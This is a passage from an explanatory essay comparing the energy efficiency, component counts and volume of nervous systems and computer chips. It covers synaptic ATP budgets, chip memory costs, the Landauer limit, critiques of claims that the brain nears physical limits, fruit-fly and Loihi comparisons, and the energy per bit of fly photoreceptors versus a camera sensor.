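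Corrected budgets still leave some energy unexplained. Howarth and colleagues calculated that rat cortex uses 27.2 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, assuming that upkeep takes a quarter of the total. Measurements in rats give 33 to 50. Howarth and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is uncertainty about upkeep's share.

The division also varies between parts of the brain, which a whole-brain average per synapse does not show. In the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, maintaining resting voltages takes 54% of the signalling energy, compared with 20% in the cortex. The cerebellum's granule cells are tiny and receive only about four inputs each, but they have long axons to keep charged, and they outnumber Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output, by 274 to 1. Together, the granule cells use 67% of the cerebellum's signalling energy, and the Purkinje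 cells use 15%.

In their preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), William Levy and Victoria Calvert separated the ATP a neuron uses to combine its inputs from the ATP it uses to send the result elsewhere. They looked for the arrangement that would give the most bits of information per joule and checked it against an audit of the human brain's energy use. They estimated that computation in the cortex uses 0.2 W and long-distance communication more than 20 times that. In the final version, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), the ratio was 35.

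That ratio depends on what counts as computing and what counts as communicating. In Howarth and colleagues' budget, half of the cortex's signalling energy goes to currents on the receiving side of synapses. Counting all of those currents as computation would give a ratio near one. Still, transmitting a neuron's output takes a large share of the energy under any definition.

### What chips use their energy for

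Chips also use much of their energy to move data. Engineers most often quote the energy figures that Mark Horowitz of Stanford published in 2014 for chips with 45-nanometre features. Newer chips use less energy for each operation, but the ranking of operations by energy use is the same.

| Step | Energy |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit integers | 3.1 pJ |
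| One 32-bit floating-point MAC | 4.6 pJ |
| Fetch 64 bits from a small on-chip memory (8 kilobytes) | 10 pJ |
| Fetch 64 bits from a larger on-chip memory (1 megabyte) | 100 pJ |
| Fetch 64 bits from a separate memory chip | 1,300–2,600 pJ |

On-chip memory is fast and close to the arithmetic units, but it needs six transistors for each bit, so it takes up a lot of space. An H100 GPU has 34 megabytes of registers and 50 megabytes of cache. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights needs 10 gigabytes, so less than 1% of it fits on the chip. The rest sits in separate memory stacks in the same package.

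Arithmetic has improved faster than memory access, which has made the imbalance worse. In 1990, Mead attributed a factor of 100 in wasted energy to wires, because the wire attached to a transistor has far more capacitance than the transistor. By 2022, according to Mead's *Neuromorphic Engineering*, this factor had grown to more than 1,000 for signals that stay on the chip. Signals that leave the chip for a circuit board take at least a thousand times as much energy as those that stay on it.

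### Where the brain's advantage comes from

The brain's advantage must lie in how brains and chips use their parts, not in better switches. Mead rejected the idea that neurons do well because they work with single molecules. A nerve membrane changes its conductance by opening many channels at once, much as a transistor switches by moving many electrons. Charging the gate of the smallest transistor took about 10^-13 J in 1990, and Mead expected this to fall to 10^-15 J (0.001 pJ) by 2000. The expected figure is well below the energy of a synaptic operation.

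Wires don't explain the difference either. A millimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads, so switching it at 0.75 V takes about 0.1 pJ, compared with 0.2 pJ for the millimetre of axon. But a spike acts on thousands of synapses, and each applies a weight stored at the synapse itself. Spread over 6,000 synapses, even the 57 pJ spike from the first section comes to about 0.01 pJ per synapse. A GPU has to fetch its weights from memory, and a single user has no batch to share that energy, which is the main reason a MAC then takes 310 pJ instead of 4.7 pJ. Keeping all the weights in on-chip memory avoids these fetches, but a large model then needs many chips or, as in the Cerebras CS-3, a whole wafer of silicon.

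Neurons also fire rarely. A human neuron with 6,000 synapses receives about 4,200 inputs a second and fires once every 1.4 seconds. A simulation that updated every connection once a millisecond would perform about 1,400 times as many operations as one that updated a connection only when a spike arrived. Saving energy seems to be a strong reason why neurons fire so rarely. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that one more spike a second from every neuron would raise the oxygen use of grey matter by 145 ml per 100 grams an hour. That is 8 mW per gram, over half of what an average gram of human brain uses, although the squid factor made their estimate too high.

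Sparse activity reduces the energy per result but increases the average energy per operation, because a silent neuron still uses energy to hold its resting voltage. If a brain fired twice as often and the extra spikes added nothing, it would use less energy per synaptic operation but more energy for the same thoughts. This is a good reason to distrust energy per operation as a measure of design.

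Arithmetic takes less energy at lower precision. The size of a circuit that multiplies two integers grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 should cut the energy by a factor of about 16. This matches Horowitz's figures of 3.1 pJ for a 32-bit multiplication and 0.2 pJ for an 8-bit one. The energy used to move and store data also falls, but only in proportion to the number of bits. Chip designers have already made much of this saving, and the 4-bit weights in some current models are about as coarse as synapses.

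Analogue signals can save more, but only at low precision. In an analogue circuit, a voltage or current directly represents a number. Two currents that flow into the same wire add up without an adding circuit, and a single transistor can compute a function that takes thousands of transistors in a digital circuit. Neurons compute in the same way with currents across their membranes. Rahul Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998) explains how noise limits these savings.

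Heat makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and C the capacitance. To tell 2^b levels apart, the full voltage V has to be about 2^b times as large as these fluctuations, so the energy is at least

CV² ≈ 4^b × kT

Each additional bit of precision quadruples the minimum energy of an analogue operation. At body temperature, this minimum is about 10^-18 J for 4 bits and 3 × 10^-16 J for 8 bits, both far below the energy of a digital multiplication. For 16 bits it is 1.8 × 10^-11 J, which is more than a digital circuit needs. Real analogue circuits use much more than these minimums, but they still use less energy than digital circuits at low precision and more at high precision.

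Errors also build up along a chain of analogue steps, while a digital circuit restores each signal to 0 or 1. Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient design combines analogue and digital processing, spreading moderately precise analogue signals over many wires and restoring them often. He suggested that brains work this way. Neurons seem to fit, since they add up inputs as continuous voltages and then send spikes, which *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* classes as effectively digital.

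A slower circuit can also use less energy because it can run at a lower voltage, and switching energy falls with the square of the voltage. A neuron's spike is about 0.1 V high, while a modern processor runs at about 0.75 V. For the same capacitance, this difference alone would reduce switching energy by a factor of 56. However, neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while processors run at billions of cycles per second. A chip at a very low voltage would also be slow, and its transistors would leak current for longer during each operation, so beyond a certain point lowering the voltage saves no energy.

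The last difference is specialisation. Mead estimated in 1990 that a typical digital operation switched 10,000 transistors, mostly to convert physical quantities into bits and rebuild arithmetic from simple logic. Modern processors still devote about a million transistors per core to floating-point arithmetic. According to Mead, circuits designed for one job, with the data kept nearby, have used between 10 and 1,000 times less power for the same operation.

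These factors overlap, so their product would be meaningless. For example, dedicated circuits are efficient partly because they keep weights next to the arithmetic units. Most of the factors aren't unique to living tissue, and accelerators already use low precision, local memory and dedicated circuits to some degree.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy of some operations, whatever the hardware. Take a memory cell that holds a 0 or a 1, and reset it to 0 without looking at what it held. Before the reset, the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can only be in one. Its entropy, a measure of the number of states a system might be in, has fallen by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat:

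minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit of information at 310 K, about body temperature, dissipates at least 2.97 × 10^-21 J. Rolf Landauer derived this limit in 1961, and physicists have since confirmed it in experiments with single particles.

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. A computation that keeps enough of its history to run backwards could in principle use less energy. However, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that Wolpert, a physicist who studies the thermodynamics of computing, said statistical physicists mostly regard such computing as a non-starter. A practical device also needs to be fast and reliable. If a bit depends on an energy barrier E, heat will flip it with a probability of about e^(-E/kT) at each opportunity. Keeping that probability below one in 10^15 requires a barrier of about 35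 kT, or 50 times the Landauer limit.

A synaptic operation uses 0.03 to 0.3 pJ, which is 10^7 to 10^8 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that a whole spike uses 23.28 pJ, enough to erase 7.8 billion bits at that minimum. Using a different method, Levy and Calvert similarly found that a neuron's computation achieves 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than the best possible. Even if a synaptic operation erased ten bits instead of one, it would still use more than a million times the minimum energy.

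### Cannell's argument that brains are near a practical limit

Jacob Cannell argued in a 2022 online essay, *Brain Efficiency*, that the brain is nevertheless close to what any practical machine could achieve. He accepts that it uses far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit for a single bit, but considers that the wrong comparison because brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, which signals have to cross. In his model, a signal dissipates at least roughly the Landauer energy in each nanometre or so of wire, so at least about a million times that per millimetre, and a reliable signal dissipates more. Most of the energy then goes to wiring, and a machine with as many connections as a brain couldn't use much less energy unless it gave up ordinary wires or irreversible computing.

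The wires and axons compared above give this argument some support, since sending a signal along a millimetre of either takes roughly the same energy. But critics objected that the model treats an engineering fact as a law of physics. The energy to charge a wire depends on its capacitance and voltage, and Landauer's principle doesn't require a loss for every nanometre a bit travels. One critic's counterexample was a copper Ethernet link, which carries 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres and uses 2 to 5 W at each end. If it carries that much in each direction, each bit takes 2 to 5 pJ per metre, while a spike takes about 200 pJ per metre of thin axon.

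This refutes the idea of a universal minimum energy per length of wire. It doesn't show that anyone could wire a brain this way, because an Ethernet cable is about 20,000 times as thick as the axon and needs complex electronics at each end. Cannell's claim is more convincing about dense bundles of very thin wires near room temperature than about computation in general.

The more precision a synapse needs, the closer its energy use is to the physical minimum. By the formula for analogue noise, an 8-bit signal needs at least 3 × 10^-16 J, so a synaptic operation would use only 100 to 1,000 times the minimum, not counting wiring. At the 4.7 bits that synapse sizes suggest, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-18 J, and a synaptic operation would use 10,000 to 100,000 times that.

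Other critics accepted Cannell's physics but denied that it settles how efficient the brain is at thinking. A brain could perform each operation with nearly the least possible energy and still use far more operations than the task requires. Because neurons are slow, evolution could only use methods that finish in a few steps, with a great many parts working in parallel. A faster machine might solve some of the same problems in many sequential steps but with far fewer operations in total. Cannell replied that he calls the brain near-optimal only by particular measures, and that the success of artificial neural networks, which work somewhat like brains, is evidence against a much more efficient method. That evidence is limited, because engineers have tried only a small share of the possible methods. The safest view seems to be Wolpert's, that the brain's high energy use makes it likely that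 evolution optimised it strongly, but that nobody understands its computation well enough to state precisely what was optimised.

### The claim of 79% efficiency

In 2026, Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reported a much stronger claim, that the brain's computation and communication take only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. The claim comes from a paper by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo in *National Science Review*. Their 2025 preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, gives the same figures and shows how they derived them.

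Ma and Guo simulated small groups of neurons arranged on a sphere to minimise the energy for connections. In one series, they started a group of five neurons in 221,551 different ways, most of which led to repeating patterns of spikes. They propose that the brain stores information in such patterns, and they estimate how many a whole brain could produce. Their highest estimate gives a storage capacity of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes.

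They then turn storage into speed. If the brain works through its entire memory once in every cycle of the pattern, and each floating-point operation takes up three numbers of 64 bits, then

operations per second = stored bits ÷ (3 × 64 × length of one cycle)

Ma and Guo's result, 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second, implies a cycle of 50 milliseconds. They assume that each operation erases 128 bits, and multiply the number of bits erased per second by the Landauer limit to get a minimum power of 2.37 W. This is 79% of the 3 W that they attribute to computing and communication, out of the brain's total of 15 to 20 W.

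The brain's power is the only measured value in this calculation, and the 3 W is an estimated share of it. The rate of operations comes from counting the patterns that a model could produce, and no experiment has shown that a brain goes through its whole memory 20 times a second, or at all. This rate is also about 9,000 to 90,000 times the rate of synaptic operations. Neurons do not calculate with 64-bit numbers, and according to the preprint itself, the proposed architecture is not well suited to floating-point operations. The comparison of the model's storage with binary memory also allows spike times to differ by as little as the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, although a spike lasts about a millisecond.

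The result is also extremely sensitive to these choices. A second method in the same preprint gives 1.72 × 10^18 operations a second, which would make the brain 22% efficient. Using the preprint's conservative estimate of storage, 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, in the formula for speed gives an efficiency of less than 0.1%. If the highest estimate had been 30% higher, the brain would have been more than 100% efficient, which is impossible.

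The closeness to the limit gives little support to Ma and Guo's model, although they treat it as support, because the model can give anything from less than 0.1% to 79%, and it gives the highest figure only when every assumption is at its most generous. If each synaptic operation is counted as erasing one bit, the Landauer limit for the whole brain is between 0.2 and 2 µW. The brain may well process information in ways that a count of arriving spikes misses, but to bring the brain within 1.26 times the limit, those other operations would have to erase at least a million times as many bits as the synaptic operations do, and no measurement suggests that they do.

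## How many parts, and how much space

We can also compare nervous systems and computers by how many parts they have and how much space those parts take up. This is harder than comparing their energy use, because they divide the same work among very different parts.

A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on or off. Its nearest counterpart in a neuron is an ion channel, a protein with a pore that opens and closes. A synapse has no single counterpart on a digital chip, which needs several memory cells to store a connection strength and separate circuits to apply it. A neuron is usually compared to a unit of an artificial network, which on most chips is a set of numbers in memory rather than a physical part. The same circuits process many such sets one after another.

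### Counting neurons, synapses and transistors

The most detailed count comes from FlyWire, which traced the neurons in one adult female fruit fly's brain through electron microscope images. Software did most of the tracing, and people corrected its mistakes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and about 130 million synapses. Only 54.5 million of those synapses link two of the listed neurons, mostly because many thin twigs in the images remain unattached to any neuron. The total also depends on how a synapse is defined, because one release site in a fly often faces several receiving neurons and FlyWire counts each pairing separately.

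An artificial network has one weight for each pair of connected units, whereas two fly neurons can share many synapses. The best match for the number of weights is therefore the number of connected pairs of neurons. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts 2.7 million, leaving out the weakest. All these figures leave out the nerve cord in the thorax. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes a later map that joins the cord to the brain.

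Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera suggests ant brains diverge*, estimate that a honeybee's brain has 613,000 cells, compared with an older estimate of 850,000 from brain slices. They blended whole brains and counted the cell nuclei in the liquid, a method explained by Stolte (2021) in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*. Stolte also gives a density of about 400,000 cells per milligram for the brain of a desert harvester ant. If the two ant brains whose oxygen use Perl and colleagues measured had the same density, they used about 18 and 39 picowatts per cell, compared with about 8 for the fruit fly's brain. At these rates, a honeybee's brain would use between 5 and 24 µW. This range includes the 7 to 15 µW estimated from the brain's mass and is well below the 56 µW estimated from vertebrate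 neurons.

The smallest wasps, of the genus *Megaphragma*, are less than 0.3 mm long. *Arthropod spatial cognition* puts the smallest insect brains at about 10,000 cells or fewer.

Intel's 2018 neuromorphic research chip, Loihi, has 2.07 billion transistors. Nvidia's Orin, the chip in a widely used family of GPU modules for robots, has about 17 billion, and its 2025 successor, Thor, is larger. Orin has no fixed number of neurons because it can run any network that fits in its memory.

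| System | Neurons | Synapses | Transistors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Megaphragma* wasp | under 10,000 | – | – |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | about 130 million | – |
| Honeybee | about 600,000 | – | – |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^14 to 10^15 | – |
| Loihi | up to 131,072 | up to 130 million | 2.07 billion |
| Orin | – | – | 17 billion |

Loihi has almost as many neurons and synapses as the fly's brain, so comparing the two is a good test of how much the choice of parts matters. The figure for ion channels in the next table is a guess that assumes 50 per synapse.

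| Part of the fly's brain | Part of Loihi | Loihi's parts for each of the fly's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron | Transistor | 15,000 |
| Synapse | Transistor | 16 |
| Synapse | Synapse | 1 |
| Neuron | Neuron | 0.9 |
| Ion channel | Transistor | 0.3 |

The similar neuron counts mean little, because a neuron on Loihi is mostly an entry in memory. Loihi 2, from 2021, has room for up to a million neurons, nearly eight times as many, with only 11% more transistors and slightly fewer synapses. The number of synapses is a better measure of such a chip's capacity, but it depends on the precision of the weights. Loihi has 33 megabytes of memory, which at six transistors a bit accounts for about three quarters of its transistors. Divided among 130 million synapses, that memory comes to two bits each.

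### Fast circuits can stand in for many slow ones

Loihi's 131,072 neurons share 128 cores, and each core updates its neurons in turn. This works because transistors are so much faster than neurons. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so updating a simulated neuron 1,000 times a second captures most of its activity. The work for a whole network is then

updates per second = number of units × updates of each unit per second

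Updating the fly's 139,255 neurons 1,000 times a second takes about 140 million updates a second. A single circuit that finished one update in every cycle of a 200 MHz clock could do them all. Updating the fly's 54.5 million synapses at the same rate takes 54.5 billion updates a second, which would need 273 such circuits. If the circuits updated a synapse only when a spike reached it, and the average neuron fired ten times a second, three would be enough.

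A chip can share its arithmetic circuits among many neurons, but not its memory. It has to store a state for every neuron and a strength for every connection, and fetching these numbers takes energy. A chip's speed therefore lets it match a brain with far fewer computing parts, but doesn't reduce the number of memory cells it needs.

Updating a small network very often does not make it equivalent to a large one. De Croon and colleagues cite a controller of 35 spiking neurons on Loihi that landed a flying robot, using the motion in its camera image, and ran at 265 kHz. This is 9.3 million neuron updates a second, about as many as the 9,300 neurons of a *Megaphragma* brain would need if each were updated 1,000 times a second. But the 35 neurons only repeat the same simple calculation, far more often than a landing robot needs. To do the work of 9,300 neurons, the same circuits would need a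 separate set of stored numbers for each one.

### One neuron as a deep network

It may also take many artificial units to compute what a single biological neuron does. To estimate how many, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used a detailed simulation of a large neuron from rat cortex, including its branching dendrites and a dozen types of ion channel. They stimulated the simulated cell's synapses with random spikes and trained artificial networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the cell would fire and what the voltage in its cell body would be.

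A network with seven layers of 128 units matched the simulation well, accounting for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage. For spikes it reached an AUC of 0.9911, which is the probability that the network scores a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random one without. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Because spikes are rare, the AUC slightly overstates how well the network predicts them. False alarms in 0.2% of the milliseconds without a spike would add two false spikes per second, more than the 0.7 per second that an average human neuron fires.

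The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the team's own institute, ELSC, puts the number of units at about 600 to 900. Most of this complexity comes from the NMDA receptor, a channel that passes current only if transmitter arrives while the membrane around it is already excited, so the effect of each synapse depends on its neighbours. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a single layer of 128 units did just as well.

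Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because a much smaller network might exist that their training didn't find. Multiplying the brain's neuron count by several hundred could therefore overestimate the number of artificial units a machine needs. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) reached the same accuracy on spikes with 53,000 parameters, and with only 8,000 in a version that first adds up neighbouring inputs along each branch.

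The newer, smaller model is better suited to the task because it has a running memory. It needs to carry about 10 to 20 slowly fading values from one millisecond to the next, much as a membrane carries its voltage. The convolutional network that Beniaguev and colleagues used has no such memory, so every millisecond it has to work out the cell's state again from a window of recent inputs. The estimate of the neuron's complexity fell by a factor of more than 1,000 with the newer model, even though both studies used the same simulated neuron.

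Even the best possible imitation of a neuron wouldn't show how many parts a task needs. The simulated cell received random input, and an animal may use only some of the responses the cell can produce. A robot that has to recognise a cup doesn't need to reproduce the exact timing of any particular cell's spikes.

In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) fixed the total number of parameters and looked for the best complexity of each unit. They used two tasks, adding two spoken digits and predicting text from Wikipedia one character at a time. Networks did badly when their units were very simple or very few. When the researchers quadrupled the parameter budget for the text task, the best number of units rose from 512 to 1,024, and the best number of memory values in each rose from 15 to 25. The results show that a network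 with fewer units can perform better for the same number of parameters. They don't explain why real neurons are complex, because real neurons work under other constraints, such as energy and volume.

### Volume and mass

Loihi and the fly's brain have about the same number of synapses, so we can also compare the space they need. Loihi covers 60 mm² of silicon. At the usual wafer thickness of about 0.78 mm, this is 47 mm³, but nearly all of it is mechanical support. The transistors and wires lie in a layer at most about 10 µm thick, so they take up at most about 0.6 mm³. The fly's synapses fit into 0.0175 mm³ of neuropil, the part of the brain made up of fibres and synapses, so the chip's working layer is up to about 34 times as large.

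It is less certain how the whole brain compares with the whole piece of silicon, because estimates of the brain's volume differ. *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* gives the fly's brain a volume of about 0.08 mm³. If neuropil takes up 60% of the brain, as in most insects, FlyWire's figure implies only 0.03 mm³. Depending on which volume is used, the silicon would be between 600 and 1,600 times as large as the brain.

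Flies pack their synapses unusually tightly. Dorkenwald and colleagues found 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre of neuropil, while mammalian cortex has less than one. Loihi's working layer has about 0.2, which is within a factor of five of cortex.

A working computer needs much more than a silicon chip. The Jetson TX2 module weighs 85 g and draws 7.5 W, so it needs another 38 g of lithium battery, at 200 watt-hours per kilogram, to run for an hour. A honeybee's 1 mg brain draws 15 µW and uses only about 3 µg of sugar an hour, partly because sugar releases about 22 times as much energy per gram as the battery stores. The brain also depends on the bee's gut and air tubes, but these serve the rest of the body too.

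Cooling adds more bulk to large machines. Nvidia's B200 releases 1,000 W of heat from processors with a volume of about 1.2 cm³. That is around 50,000 times the power per unit volume of a human brain, so the processors need metal plates and fans or pumps far larger than themselves. The blood that delivers fuel to the brain also carries away its heat.

### Why wiring takes up so much room

In most insects, neuropil takes up about 60% of the brain and cell bodies the other 40%. *Extremely small wasps independently lost the nuclei in the brain neurons* (Polilov, Hakimi and Makarova, 2023) describes wasps that don't have room for both. *Megaphragma* wasps, and two species from another family, grow a normal brain as pupae and then dissolve the cell bodies and nuclei of 95–97% of its cells. The remaining brain is about 95% neuropil, and the adults can still fly, mate and find hosts. *Structure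 of the Brain of the Smallest Coleoptera* gives the volume of one *Megaphragma* brain as 0.041 nanolitres, equal to a cube with sides of 34 µm. A square of that width on a modern chip holds about 7 kilobytes of fast memory.

Wiring takes up so much space because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons. If every neuron in the fly's brain sent a connection to every other, there would be 19 billion connections. The brain has 2.7 million connected pairs, about one in 7,000 of the possible connections. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* reports evidence that dense packing was important in the evolution of the fly's brain.

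Chip designers face the same problem. Around 1960, E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, noticed a regularity in the number of wires that leave a block of circuits:

wires leaving the block = t × g^p

Here g is the number of logic gates in the block, t is the number of wires for a single gate, and p is usually between 0.5 and 0.8. With p = 0.7, a block with 100 times as many gates has 25 times as many wires leaving it. On a flat chip, the edge of the block is only 10 times as long, so the wires have to go into additional layers. A modern processor has a dozen or more layers of metal wiring above its transistors. If the block were three-dimensional, its surface would be 22 times as large, which is almost as great an increase as that in the number of wires. This is one advantage of a brain's three-dimensional structure.

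Thinner axons would save space, because an axon's volume grows with the square of its diameter. But ion channels sometimes open at random, and in a thin axon this matters more. The current through one open channel meets a higher resistance there, so it changes the voltage more:

voltage change ∝ d^(-3/2)

where d is the diameter of the axon. Reducing the diameter from 1 µm to 0.1 µm makes the effect of one channel about 32 times as large. In an axon much thinner than that, a stray opening can raise the voltage enough to open neighbouring channels and set off a spike that carries no signal. Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin found this limit in simulations in 2005, and the thinnest spiking axons that anatomists have found are close to it. Copper wires have no channels, and the narrowest ones on current chips are several times thinner than 0.1 µm.

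### How much a brain can store

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the storage capacity of the human brain by assuming that each synapse holds 4.7 bits:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 4.7 bits = 59 to 590 terabytes

The largest of the 170 accelerators in his comparison has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the brain would hold 200 to 2,000 times as much. Reaching even the lower estimate would take about 205 such accelerators. Nvidia sells racks of 72 that weigh about 1.4 tonnes each, so 205 accelerators would need three racks.

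This limit applies to fast memory close to a processor, not to silicon in general. A microSD card that holds a terabyte measures 15 × 11 × 1 mm. A stack of 590 cards would match the higher estimate and occupy 97 cm³, less than a tenth of the volume of a human brain. But reading all of one card takes more than an hour, while a brain can use any of its synapses within milliseconds.

The figure of 4.7 bits per synapse is much less certain than the memory of a chip. Thomas Bartol and colleagues derived it from a small piece of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, where they found pairs of synapses that the same axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so they should have been equally strong. Their sizes differed so little that the full range of synapse sizes could contain about 26 distinguishable steps, or 4.7 bits. Olin-Ammentorp applies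 this value to every synapse in the human brain, although a similar study of another part of the rat hippocampus found only about two to three bits. At two bits, the estimate falls to between 25 and 250 terabytes.

Size is also only an indirect measure of strength. Synapses grow and shrink from day to day even when the animal learns nothing, and unreliable transmitter release makes similar strengths harder to distinguish at the receiving neuron. Where two neurons share several synapses, some of the stored information may be redundant. This suggests a lower capacity, but neurons may also store information outside their synapses, for example in how easily a dendrite responds.

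The estimate also leaves out which neurons connect. In a brain, an axon leads to its target, so there is no address to store. A computer that stores an irregular network has to list the target of each connection. Identifying one of the fly's 139,255 neurons takes about 17 bits, more than three times the 4.7 bits for the connection's strength, and identifying one of 86 billion human neurons takes more than 36. Most artificial networks avoid this by connecting their units in regular blocks, so a weight's position in memory identifies the two units it links.

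## Turning light into signals and detecting motion

A photoreceptor and a pixel both measure the brightness of one small patch of the scene, so we can compare their energy use without deciding how many multiplications a synapse is equivalent to. We can divide each device's power by the information it delivers in bits per second to get the energy it uses per bit.

### The energy of one bit in a fly's eye

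Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, used fine glass electrodes to record from single photoreceptors in living flies. They compared two large, fast species, the blowfly *Calliphora vicina* and the flesh fly *Sarcophaga carnaria*, with two small fruit fly species, *Drosophila virilis* and *Drosophila melanogaster*. Each facet of a fly's eye has eight photoreceptors, and the researchers recorded from the six that supply most of the signals for motion vision.

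They first dimmed the light until the cell's voltage showed a separate blip for each photon, then counted the blips to find how many photons the cell was registering per second. They then removed filters of known strength until the rate reached about 10 million photons per second, within a factor of five of full daylight. At each light level, the light flickered randomly around its average with a contrast (the standard deviation of the brightness divided by its mean) of 0.32, close to that of natural scenes.

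The cell saw the same half-second of flicker 50 times. Averaging the 50 responses cancels the noise and leaves the signal, and subtracting that average from each response leaves the noise. Shannon's formula then gives the information rate:

bits per second = ∫ log₂(1 + S(f) ÷ N(f)) df

where S and N are the power of the signal and of the noise at frequency f. At frequencies where the signal is as strong as the noise, each hertz of bandwidth adds one bit per second. Where it is 15 times as strong, each hertz adds four.

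In the brightest light, the flesh fly's photoreceptors transmitted 1,130 bits a second, the blowfly's 955, those of *D. virilis* 512 and those of *D. melanogaster* 197. The large flies' cells had less noise and were much faster. The flesh fly's cells carried almost half their information at frequencies between 100 and 300 Hz, where *D. melanogaster* transmitted very little.

To estimate energy use, Niven and colleagues measured each cell's voltage and electrical resistance and put them into a model of the membrane. The model has channels that open in light and pull the voltage towards −5 millivolts, potassium channels that pull it towards −85 millivolts, and the sodium pump. In steady light, the pump must bring in as much potassium as leaks out, and all the currents must add up to zero. Given these conditions, the measured voltage and resistance determine how fast the pump must run. The model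 gives 7 × 10^9 ATP molecules a second for a blowfly photoreceptor in bright light, close to the 6.5 × 10^9 obtained independently from the retina's oxygen use. It leaves out the energy used to make new proteins and to run the chemical reactions by which absorbed light opens the channels, each of which probably adds less than 10%.

Dividing by the information rate gives the energy per bit:

7 × 10^9 ATP per second ÷ 955 bits per second ≈ 7 million ATP per bit ≈ 0.6 pJ per bit

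The cell's total power is about 0.56 nanowatts (nW).

At full rate, the large flies' cells transmit about five times as much information as those of the fruit fly *D. melanogaster* but use about 25 times as much energy, so each bit takes about five times as much energy. When both cells transmit at the same rate, each bit takes about ten times as much energy in the large cell, because it is running far below its capacity. Niven and colleagues estimate that energy use grows with the maximum rate to the power of 1.7, so doubling the rate takes about 3.2 times the energy. They treat that exponent as preliminary because it is based on only four species.

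A faster cell uses more energy largely because it needs a leakier membrane. The membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and its voltage can follow rapid changes only if the charge drains quickly through open channels. Ion pumps then use energy to return every ion that leaks. Reducing noise also takes more energy. A photoreceptor catches photons in tens of thousands of tiny membrane tubes called microvilli. More microvilli reduce noise, but they require more membrane and larger currents, and doubling the signal-to-noise ratio adds at most one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth.

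Photoreceptors also use a lot of energy when idle. In complete darkness, a blowfly's photoreceptor uses about 2 × 10^9 ATP molecules a second, and across the four species, energy use in the dark averages about 20% of the maximum. As with an idling circuit board, this raises the energy used per bit when there is little to transmit. In the large flies, a bit takes about ten times as much energy in dim light as in bright light.

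We can also use these figures to estimate how much power the eyes add to that of an excised brain. A fruit fly has about 750 facets in each eye, and so about 9,000 photoreceptors of this type. At one twenty-fifth of the blowfly's rate per cell, they use about 0.2 µW in daylight, compared with about 1.1 µW for the brain. A blowfly has about 5,000 facets in each eye, and its 60,000 photoreceptors of this type use about 34 µW.

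### Pixels, events and bits

The Crazyflie's 4.4 g add-on board carries a small greyscale camera chip, the HM01B0. Its maker, Himax, rates it at under 2 mW for 320 × 240 pixels at 30 frames a second:

2 mW ÷ (76,800 pixels × 30 per second) ≈ 870 pJ per pixel reading

Each reading is an 8-bit number, so this is about 110 pJ per raw bit. We can't compare that directly with the fly's 0.6 pJ, because Shannon's formula counts only what the light contributed, while some of the camera's eight bits record noise. Suppose a pixel collects 2,500 electrons on average. Because photons arrive at random, the count varies by about √2,500 = 50 even in steady light. At the contrast that Niven and colleagues used, the scene itself varies the count by 800, so the signal has 256 times the power of the noise, and one reading contains

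½ × log₂(1 + 256) ≈ 4 bits

The camera therefore uses about 220 pJ per bit of information, roughly 370 times as much as the blowfly photoreceptor. This estimate depends little on the assumed 2,500 electrons, since four times as many would add only one bit.

Another correction to the comparison is in the camera's favour. In a fly's eye, six photoreceptors under six different facets receive light from nearly the same point, so much of what they transmit is the same. Their signals converge on the same neurons. Pooling six equal signals raises the signal-to-noise ratio sixfold, which adds at most 2.6 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Over 300 Hz, this raises the blowfly's information rate from 955 to about 1,700 bits per second, for six times the energy. That is 2 pJ per bit, about a hundredth of the camera's figure. Some information is also repeated between neighbouring pixels in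 the camera and between neighbouring facets in the fly's eye.

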